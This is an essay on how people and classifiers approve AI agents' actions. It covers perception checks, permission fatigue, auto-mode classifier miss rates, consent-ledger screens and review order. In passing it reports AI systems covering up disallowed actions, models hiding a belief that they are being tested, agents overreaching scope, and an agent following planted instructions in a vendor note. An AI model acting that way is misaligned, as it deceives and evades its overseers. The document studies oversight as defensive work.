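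On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Several other drivers went past. The car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas, but there was no crash.

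The car had stopped correctly, but the check undid the stop. This was almost purely a perception check, because the worker judged the scene and the car's software decided how to respond.

A narrow question like this is quick to answer and easy to audit. The worker doesn't need to know the car's route or decide how it should drive, and investigators can compare the answer with video from the bus's own cameras.

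But the question combined two facts. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the worker couldn't see them, and the car had no way to distinguish these. The question also didn't include a warning that the car might drive past the bus after a "No". Such a warning could have prompted the worker to look longer. Asking separately about the bus and the stop arms, with a "can't tell" option for each, would take only slightly longer. It's unclear whether this would have helped here, because the NTSB account doesn't explain the worker's answer and the agency had not yet determined the probable cause.

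It is also unclear whether the car could have rejected the answer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote workers "provide advice which the system can decide to use or reject". *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies that develop driverless vehicles, found that all seven gave assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The report argues that the Austin case casts doubt on those assurances. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, told the senator in a letter released by his office that its system follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so.

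The vehicle's ability to overrule a worker is a better safeguard against a bad suggestion than against a false fact. If a worker suggests driving round an obstacle, the vehicle's sensors may show that the gap is too narrow. A false fact is harder to catch because it changes what the vehicle takes to be safe. If the software accepts a worker's false answer that no school bus is loading, driving on looks like the right action. The vehicle also presumably asked because its own evidence had not settled the matter, so it has weak grounds for overruling the worker.

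Still, waiting too long delays traffic, while passing a loading bus endangers children, so there is good reason to make a "No" harder to act on than a "Yes". The car could wait until a second worker agrees or its cameras show that the stop arms have folded. But this would also hold the car back when the first worker's "No" is correct, and it might sit in front of a parked bus until somebody moves it. Outsiders can't easily weigh the two risks, because all seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often remote workers intervene.

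The senator also asks in the report whether a slow connection had given the worker an outdated picture. Waymo says the median one-way delay for its US centres is about 150 milliseconds, so delay could explain the error only if the connection was much slower than usual.

The worker's answer may not fully explain what happened. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes when Waymo recalled its cars' software in December 2025. Waymo said then that a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then driving on. If some of that tendency remained in January, the software may have accepted a "No" too easily.

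### What an agent's own account is worth

An easy way to start a perception check is to ask the agent what it believes or read its working notes. The overseer then knows what to test, but not whether the belief is true. If an agent guesses a job's owner from the job's name and then writes "this job belongs to the user", the note adds no evidence for the guess.

The account may also be incomplete, as in the harmful sessions where Wang, Alam and colleagues found that agents had read about a hazard and never mentioned it. This problem may be growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a concern at Anthropic that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.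 OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also sometimes tried to cover up disallowed actions, so an overseer can't assume that an agent's account is candid.

Researchers are therefore building tools that read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the original numbers from that description alone. The closer the match, the more information the description must have carried.

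When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A perception check needs to find unstated beliefs like these. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward faithful or easily understood descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. An overseer deciding whether to approve a deletion may not have time to do the same.

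Another tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning, partly by filtering out spurious words. They present the work as preliminary.

As of December 2026, Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. In a perception check, they would most plausibly help to draw up the list of facts. They might show that the agent in the cluster example was guessing about the owner even though its notes showed no doubt, which would give the overseer a reason to query the cluster. They can't replace that query, because even a perfect reading would show only what the agent believes,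 not whether it is true. They also require access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent a closed model over the internet generally don't have.

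## How approval of actions works, and how it wears out

An overseer who has confirmed every fact about the cluster still has to decide whether the deletion should run. An agent can know who owns a job and still lack permission to cancel it, so *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark for when agents should ask before acting, treats lack of permission as a separate reason to ask. Before authorizing an action, the overseer has to determine what it will do, whether the user's instructions cover it, and whether anyone can undo it.

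### What a command will do

The text of a command often doesn't show what the command will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes "make clean && make", and a project file called the Makefile determines what "clean" deletes. In one workspace it deletes the build folder, but in another it deletes the source code and its entire history. An overseer who reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

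Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the workspace and runs the command with the network switched off. It then gives a short report of what changed to a separate model, the approver. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the snapshot. Wu and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command called a tool that destroyed a file. Each task also had a safe version, with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

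When the approver read the whole conversation but no report, harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With a report of the observed effects, harm fell to 7.8% and the approver blocked only 1.0% of the twins. When the report instead gave a model's prediction of the effects, harm fell further, to 3.9%, but the approver again blocked 61.8% of the twins. A reviewer can prevent harm by refusing every command whose effects it can't see, but observing the effects let the approver reduce harm while refusing few harmless commands.

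"This command deletes only build files" is a claim about the world, so testing it is a perception check. But the claim doesn't come up until the agent proposes the command, so this part of the perception check is hard to move to an earlier checkpoint. Caper runs this check as part of reaching a single verdict.

Caper can undo changes inside its container but can't recall a message or a payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that software practitioners also consider whether an action can be undone. In interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, participants distinguished deleting something they could easily restore from making a permanent change to a system. The paper recommends that prompts show whether an action can be rolled back, and how.

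### One dangerous command among the safe ones

Most approval prompts put these questions to someone who is busy with something else. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well people answer them. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

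The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked the same commands 937 times, or 89.0%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed, so blocking a command when either objected would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The remaining 110 commands got past both.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even early in a session, before they had much reason to be tired, testers let through about five in six dangerous commands.

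The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own database is at risk. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. It doesn't report how often the people or the classifier stopped safe actions in this experiment, which matters because any reviewer can catch more dangerous actions by refusing more actions overall. The planted commands were also obviously dangerous. An action that looks routine because the belief behind it is false, such as deleting the originals after a copy, would probably be harder for both people and the classifier to catch, so the results are weak evidence about false-belief errors.

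Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so differences between the two groups of users may explain part of the gap. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, accepts that people tire of confirming actions but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands in the tester study. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have stopped planted instructions. In an example he describes, the danger is again in what the command calls: a malicious package tells an agent to fetch some files before running the tests, and the fetching tool steals data.

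In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, or 93% according to an earlier article by Anthropic. The rejection rates, 3% for prompts and 39% for plans, count refusals whether or not the proposal was bad, so they don't measure the share of bad proposals that people catch. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 10 catches every dangerous prompt with a rejection rate of only 1%, while a reviewer who refuses 30 harmless ones instead has a rejection rate of 3% and catches none.

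Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which proposals were bad. In the tester study, the vendor knew because it had used a seeded error, which is a known error placed among real cases to measure how often reviewers catch it. Nobody seeded errors in the plans, so the share of bad plans that users catch is unknown.

### Fatigue, habit and thin prompts

One developer told Salerno and colleagues that they were concerned at first, but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people probably understate this. Some interviewees also blamed deadlines. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or hurry rather than preference,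 so a tool that learns from past clicks could infer preferences the user doesn't have.

Other users stop the prompts from appearing. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to skip the prompt for some shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An approval rate leaves out commands that run without a prompt.

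The design of commercial agents contributes to the problem. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that the commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they can neither inspect nor control. The frequent prompts also tend to be uninformative. Commercial products usually show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks as the least informative of the formats it compares.

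Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage compounds. People who only approve an agent's work lose the practice and awareness they would need to step in. If developers then count approvals as successes when training or evaluating agents, the agents may drift towards confident summaries that are easy to approve without scrutiny. The first claim draws on decades of automation research, but the second is a hypothesis that Mitchell and colleagues have not tested.

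Fatigue doesn't explain every bad approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or refuse each of 18 actions in a simulated day. The prompts were in plain language, and deciding on all 18 took a little over two minutes. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants approved these 40% of the time. Most (88%) let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and 35% let it read recent bank transactions.

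Some of those approvals may not be errors. Users who approve something they never requested may be extending the agent's permission, which they are entitled to do. A user can create the permission to delete a job by approving the deletion, whereas querying the cluster for the job's owner only reveals a fact. A low catch rate on actions outside the original request is therefore weaker evidence of careless review than a low catch rate on plainly destructive commands.

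### Handing approval to a classifier

An automated checker doesn't get tired. Auto mode has two layers, a filter for planted instructions and a classifier, which also checks work that one agent delegates to another. These layers resemble a perception check followed by an authorization, but neither tests whether the agent's beliefs are true.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast yes-or-no filter leans towards blocking, and anything it flags goes to a slower stage that reasons before deciding. In March 2026 Anthropic reported results for 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of real overeager actions that got through, from 6.6% to the 17% mentioned earlier. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly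 be between 9% and 30%.

A second checkpoint can increase or reduce false stops, depending on what the second reviewer has the power to do. If the reviewer can only release actions that the first checkpoint stopped, there may be fewer false stops, but nothing new will be caught. Two checkpoints that can each block an action catch more but also produce more false stops.

Most of the misses happened because the classifier misread consent, even though it is already instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions further, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

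### When nobody has stated the rule

Outside tests have concentrated on consent. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests that left the target or scope partly open, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Auto mode's classifier allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it judged and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. It did not review 93 of the agent's 253 attempts to change something, because the agent made them by editing files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. Fifty-one of those 93 were unsafe. Ji and colleagues caution that their test deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

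Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same requests on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and a third coding agent, Qwen Code. The agents' checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions, respectively. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The benchmark's answer key allowed only the user's own files to be deleted, a rule that a checker would have had to guess even if it knew who owned every file.

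The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, such as the owner and project, and resubmitted the same actions. Claude Code's checker now missed 8%, Qwen Code's 20%, and Codex's between 20% and 26% across two runs. False stops fell to 2% or 3%. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs, so stating the scope prevented the errors before any action reached a checkpoint.

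Yang and colleagues took those sentences from the answer key, while real users would have to write their own. Yan found that people may put this off. Another 35 participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When they were then asked during the task, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw.

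Even when a rule is stated, a reviewer can approve an action that breaks it if the risk seems low enough. The Codex reviewer rates both how well the user has authorized an action and how much harm it could do. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked the 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, nearly always citing small scale or reversibility. Cancelling a colleague's job does less damage if the job can be restarted, but the user still hasn't asked for it.

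### What hiding the agent's account costs

Besides the problem of ambiguous requests, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions that the classifier may not know enough about the user's systems to recognise a risk. This is partly deliberate, because Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, for example by writing that "this target is definitely agent-owned". A classifier that read such messages would be making a primed check.

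Anthropic also tried showing the classifier the full transcript, but the classifier did worse on the overeager actions, perhaps because a shorter transcript is easier to read. When it saw only the commands, without the user's messages, it had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

Hiding the output of the agent's tools from the classifier keeps out planted instructions, but it leaves the classifier unable to check whether the agent looked up job abc123 or invented it.

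Yang and colleagues measured this downside. They rebuilt Qwen Code's checker to run with nine models, then varied the information it received. The table gives the share of out-of-scope actions that the checker approved.

| What the checker sees | Request as written | Request with permitted scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| User's request and agent's commands | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus tool outputs | 62% | 2% |
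| The same, plus each target's current owner and status | 59% | 1% |

The extra facts reduced misses overall only once the checker had a rule to apply to them. They mattered most for cancelling jobs, where the command contains only an identifier. With the rule stated, the checker missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations when tool outputs were hidden and 4% when they were visible. The test included no planted instructions in the checker's input, so it measures the misses caused by hiding the outputs but not the attacks that hiding them might prevent. The checker always gave a single verdict, so the improvement came from better information and clearer rules, without a separate checkpoint.

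Anthropic has since adopted a compromise in which the system looks up selected facts and gives them to the classifier. Besides running the status query before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the system now does a lookup before a push, which sends code to another repository. The lookup shows whether the destination is public, private or trusted, since the same command can be routine or a leak. These facts come from the repository, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

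The additions came out of a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After the changes, the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic added new rules about handling data at the same time, so the extra facts may not explain the whole drop. The attacks were also malicious, unlike an honest mistake about a job. The lookups cover only facts that Anthropic thought to include, and neither would return the owner of job abc123.

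## One screen or two, and what the reviewer sees first

Anthropic's lookups place a few facts beside the command for an automated checker to use. A designer can do the same for a person by adding facts such as the job's owner and the user's own words to the approval prompt. If people use those facts well, a single checkpoint can cover both what the agent believes and what it proposes to do, and a second may not be worth the interruption. How well people use the facts may depend on how the screen arranges them and whether they appear before or after the proposed action.

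### An attachment built from the wrong data

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by filling a file called report.csv with raw rows from the invoices. It then requests approval to send the auditor this file.

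Every part of this request looks permitted. The agent is allowed to send files, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. A reviewer wouldn't see the problem even in the exact command. To find it, they have to connect the attachment with the earlier step where the agent copied the rows, and with the restriction the user stated at the start. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the command.

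The request makes sense only if report.csv contains nothing but totals, and it contains more than that. The agent may have believed the file held only totals, or it may have taken the vendor's note for a new instruction. Either way, a perception check would expose the problem because it covers what the agent put in the file.

The researchers designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A monitor behind it records each tool call and its effects directly, without relying on the agent's description, and tracks which files came from which. If the agent reads a sensitive file while producing a new one, the monitor treats the new file as derived from the sensitive one. This rule is deliberately cautious, because the agent may not have copied anything. A genuine file of totals is also derived from the raw rows, so the record has to show what the agent did with the rows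 as well as where they came from.

The screen shows the user's restriction word for word and lists the tool, file and recipient. Approval covers only those exact details. A statement just above the buttons gives the consequence: the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows", and sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the restriction. The reviewer can also open the recorded events that support the statement.

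### Four versions of one prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and approved or refused 12 proposals, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions.

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
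| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

The top two interfaces in the table are action checks, and the bottom two put both questions on one screen. Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first row to the last, without a second checkpoint. A fair test of two checkpoints would therefore compare them with the interface in the last row.

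Most of the drop, 22.5 points, came from adding information. The other 8.3 points came from organizing the same information around the consequence, but this effect is uncertain. After adjusting for the type of task, its length and the order of the trials, Hossain and colleagues estimated a difference of 7.9 points in the new screen's favour, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. With 20 people per interface, the study was too small to establish whether the new layout helps. With either layout, reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

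The extra evidence takes time to read. At the median speeds, someone who answers 50 prompts a day would spend about 14 minutes on plain prompts or 28 minutes on the organized ones. The volunteers also rated both detailed screens much more demanding than the plain prompt.

Unsafe proposals are much rarer in ordinary work than in this study. If 10 of 1,000 proposals were unsafe and the study's rates held, reviewers using the plain prompt would stop four or five unsafe actions and about 80 sound ones. With the organized screen, they would stop seven or eight unsafe actions and about 140 sound ones, which is roughly 20 extra false stops for each extra catch. The rates probably wouldn't hold, because people who seldom see a bad proposal tend to stop looking for one, which would reduce both catches and false stops.

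Some of these decisions may not need a person. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. When it could block actions, malicious runs with an unauthorized effect fell from 52 to 6 of 120 with one small model and from 58 to 7 with another, but each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should block the violations it can identify and send the unknowns to a person, along with a description of the missing evidence.

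That arrangement needs a complete record. When the researchers hid part of it, the monitor caught only 64% of the cumulative violations. It also blocked every unknown, so the agents finished only 77% of the harmless tasks. The volunteers saw only correct consequence statements. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include wrong ones, since a confident but false summary could mislead the people it is meant to help.

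### A checklist drawn from the agent's log

Researchers at Microsoft have seen something similar. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows a running log of its steps with screenshots.

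In one task, participants asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart. One participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. This participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart held only two. The cart was the outside evidence, and counting its contents would have taken a few seconds.

That was the only failure in nine attempts at the pizza order. A harder task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

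In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarizing the agent's work. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, so a summary of the steps is a poor way to find a false premise.

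For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface. The interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half with the new interface and half with the old. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new interface and 35 (72.9%) with the old. The published averages imply that the two extra correct judgments came from accepting more of the sound answers, since participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. With the new interface, they took about 230 seconds to catch a wrong answer instead of 271, although with so few people that could be chance. They were also more confident in their verdict when they missed a wrong answer, at 4.8 on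 a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

One likely reason is that the researchers, who prepared the marks by hand, followed the agent's log. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the list showed a green tick, so the reviewer could see an agent's false belief presented as a confirmed fact. The consent ledger took its facts from a separate record, and its users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than that of people who read the plain log. The two experiments differ in many other ways. For example, Microsoft's participants judged finished answers rather than pending actions. Still, the comparison suggests that listing an agent's assumptions helps only if someone checks them against outside evidence.

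How much effort checking takes also matters. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people against manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. A screen that showed the cart's contents beside the log would meet that condition, but a long log with a checklist above it may not.

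### Displays of status and displays of commands

The volunteers who used the consent ledger saw the proposed action and the evidence together, and Microsoft's participants saw the agent's answer along with its log. A reviewer who already knows the proposed action may read the evidence as support for it. A separate perception check could avoid this by hiding the proposal until the reviewer has judged the facts.

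*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) makes a related comparison in aviation, between status displays, which show a pilot the condition of the aircraft, and command displays, which show the pilot what to do about it. Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. The researchers made the displays inaccurate on some of the approaches.

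Accurate information of either kind helped the pilots. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than pilots with no display, and the drop in performance was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. The researchers concluded that status displays may be the better choice in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

An approval prompt resembles a command display because it shows the reviewer an action, while a perception check that hides the action resembles a status display. But false status information also harmed the pilots' performance, so hiding the recommended action removes only its added influence, and a false picture of the situation can still mislead the reviewer. No pilot saw the status first and then the command, as a reviewer would with two checkpoints.

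A 2014 meta-analysis looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. For each experiment, it ranked the versions from least to most automated and calculated how well that ranking matched the ranking by performance. A score of +1 means more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means it always went with worse. The average was +0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to take over by hand.

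Six of the experiments, including those by Sarter and Schroeder, Crocoll and Coury (1990), and Rovira and colleagues (2007), compared aids that only assess the situation with aids that also help select an action. The averages for these six were +0.68 and −0.90. In the meta-analysis, the main danger therefore lies in the step from assessing a situation to choosing what to do, and the two checkpoints would divide the work at that step.

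The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after a breakdown, and neither is among the three named above. A breakdown also differs from bad advice, because people know they have to take over when automation stops, whereas an agent with a false belief keeps working and asks for approval as usual. In a reply to another automation researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly to using experiments like these to predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, which they consider essentially unpredictable.

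### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

More direct evidence comes from experiments that change what people see first. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports one in which nearly 300 participants estimated a number. Some saw an anchor, a figure that might sway them, before they read the background information, and others saw it afterwards. Those who saw the anchor first stayed closer to it. Their average estimate lay 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value, compared with 68% for those who saw it afterwards. The size of this effect is somewhat doubtful, because the paper gives a standardized figure of 0.52, while its own averages imply about 0.79.

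In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied what happens when the machine's answer is a recommendation. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but a quarter of the time it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They either chose an answer before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

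When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% with the three slower designs combined, and 49% with no AI. The slower designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three, so the benefit may come from any pause and not specifically from answering first. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, people did no better with the slower designs than when they saw the suggestion immediately. Participants also tended to give lower ratings to the designs that protected them best.

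Dong Yan's experiment in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (September 2026) better isolates the effect of order. Trainee teachers read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each one, chose a teaching plan and the reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely speaks in class but takes notes and finishes the work. The misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement and recommended calling on students at random, so it contained both a false belief about the student and an action based on that belief.

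Of the 240 trainees, 80 recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, 80 saw the advice first, and 80 had no advice. Both advised groups read the same scenarios and the same recommendations, half of them misleading, and both could revise their first answer. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.91 times as high for those who had answered first (95% interval 1.41 to 2.59). If the advice-first group had got half of these answers right, this ratio would put the answer-first group at about 66%. The improvement appeared in both the plans and the reasons.

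When the advice was good, answering first may have done slight harm. The odds ratio was 0.82, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.13, so the true effect could range from a moderate loss to a small gain. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up. Dong Yan also notes that answering first changed more than the timing, since trainees had to produce a complete answer without help.

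This experiment is better evidence about separation than the consent-ledger study because both groups had the same information. It supports having reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's. But the trainees' first answer covered both the situation and what to do about it, so the experiment doesn't show that reviewers should judge the facts and the action at separate points.

People can still be swayed by advice after committing to an answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own assessment, saw an AI's and then gave a final one. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's assessment, whether or not that improved their answer, and time pressure increased the AI's influence. Moving halfway can be sensible when both opinions carry information, but it is less sensible for a question like who owns a job, which has no halfway answer and which the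 reviewer can look up.

Some attempts to slow people down have failed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence among psychiatric patients, and three such interventions did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. Delaying the recommendation can also mean that people never see it. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of urgent medical decisions, participants saw the patient's information first and the AI's recommendation later. In 134 of 408 cases, they had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared, so they missed any good advice as well as any bad.

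Advice also discourages people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that participants declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Offering money for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. A perception check depends on reviewers reporting unknowns, such as a job whose owner the cluster doesn't list. If a proposed deletion has the same effect as advice, a reviewer who sees it first may answer "probably the user's" instead of "unknown".

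### Which checkpoint should come first

If a designer uses two checkpoints, these experiments support putting the perception check first and hiding the proposed action until the reviewer has answered. In the reverse order, a reviewer who had just approved a deletion would have a reason to justify that approval when looking up the job's owner.

Nobody knows which facts matter until the agent proposes an action, but only the software needs to see the proposal, so the action can stay hidden from the reviewer. The software can read the command to delete job abc123, work out that ownership matters, and ask the reviewer "Who owns job abc123?" next to the cluster's record. Asking "Is this the user's job?" instead would prompt the reviewer to confirm the agent's answer, so the check would be primed even with the command hidden.

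Even when the action is hidden, the question may hint at it. Hiding the action also hides the stakes, as in Waymo's question about the school bus. A prompt could state the stakes without naming the action, such as by saying that a permanent change depends on the answer.

Order probably matters little when the evidence is clear, as when checking whether the owner's name matches the user's. The experiments used tasks that called for interpretation, such as judging a meal from a photograph or a student from a few observations. The closest equivalent for an agent is judging whether the user gave permission. A reviewer who has just seen a command to overwrite a branch's history may find it easier to read "clean up the PR" as consent than one who has seen only the user's message. Reviewers could instead say what the message allows before they see the command.

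Agents are also right far more often than the advisers in these experiments, whose advice was bad a quarter or half of the time. Answering first helps only when the agent is wrong, but it takes time at every prompt and may lead reviewers to resist some sound proposals. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a permanent deletion than for an edit the user can undo.

A designer can get two verdicts in this order while interrupting the reviewer only once. A single prompt can show the cluster's record and the question of who owns the job, then reveal the delete command after the reviewer answers. To test whether the order helps, researchers could give two groups the same record and question but show only one group the command from the start.

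## What clinical decision support shows

Hospitals have tested a check much like asking who owns job abc123. Before a doctor orders a drug or a scan, software makes the doctor confirm the patient's identity. This is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that advises or warns clinicians while they treat patients. Some of the trials cover hundreds of thousands of decisions made during ordinary work, far more than the experiments on approval screens cover.

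### The right order for the wrong patient

In most American hospitals, clinicians order drugs, tests and procedures by opening a patient's electronic record, choosing what they want, and signing the order. A wrong-patient order is one that a clinician enters in one patient's record but intends for another.

Suppose a doctor has decided to give Mr Jones an antibiotic. A nurse asks about Mr Smith, so the doctor opens Mr Smith's record to answer, then enters the antibiotic there. This is a clear example of a false-belief error, because the antibiotic is the right treatment for the patient the doctor thinks is on the screen. A colleague who reviewed only the drug and dose would find nothing wrong.

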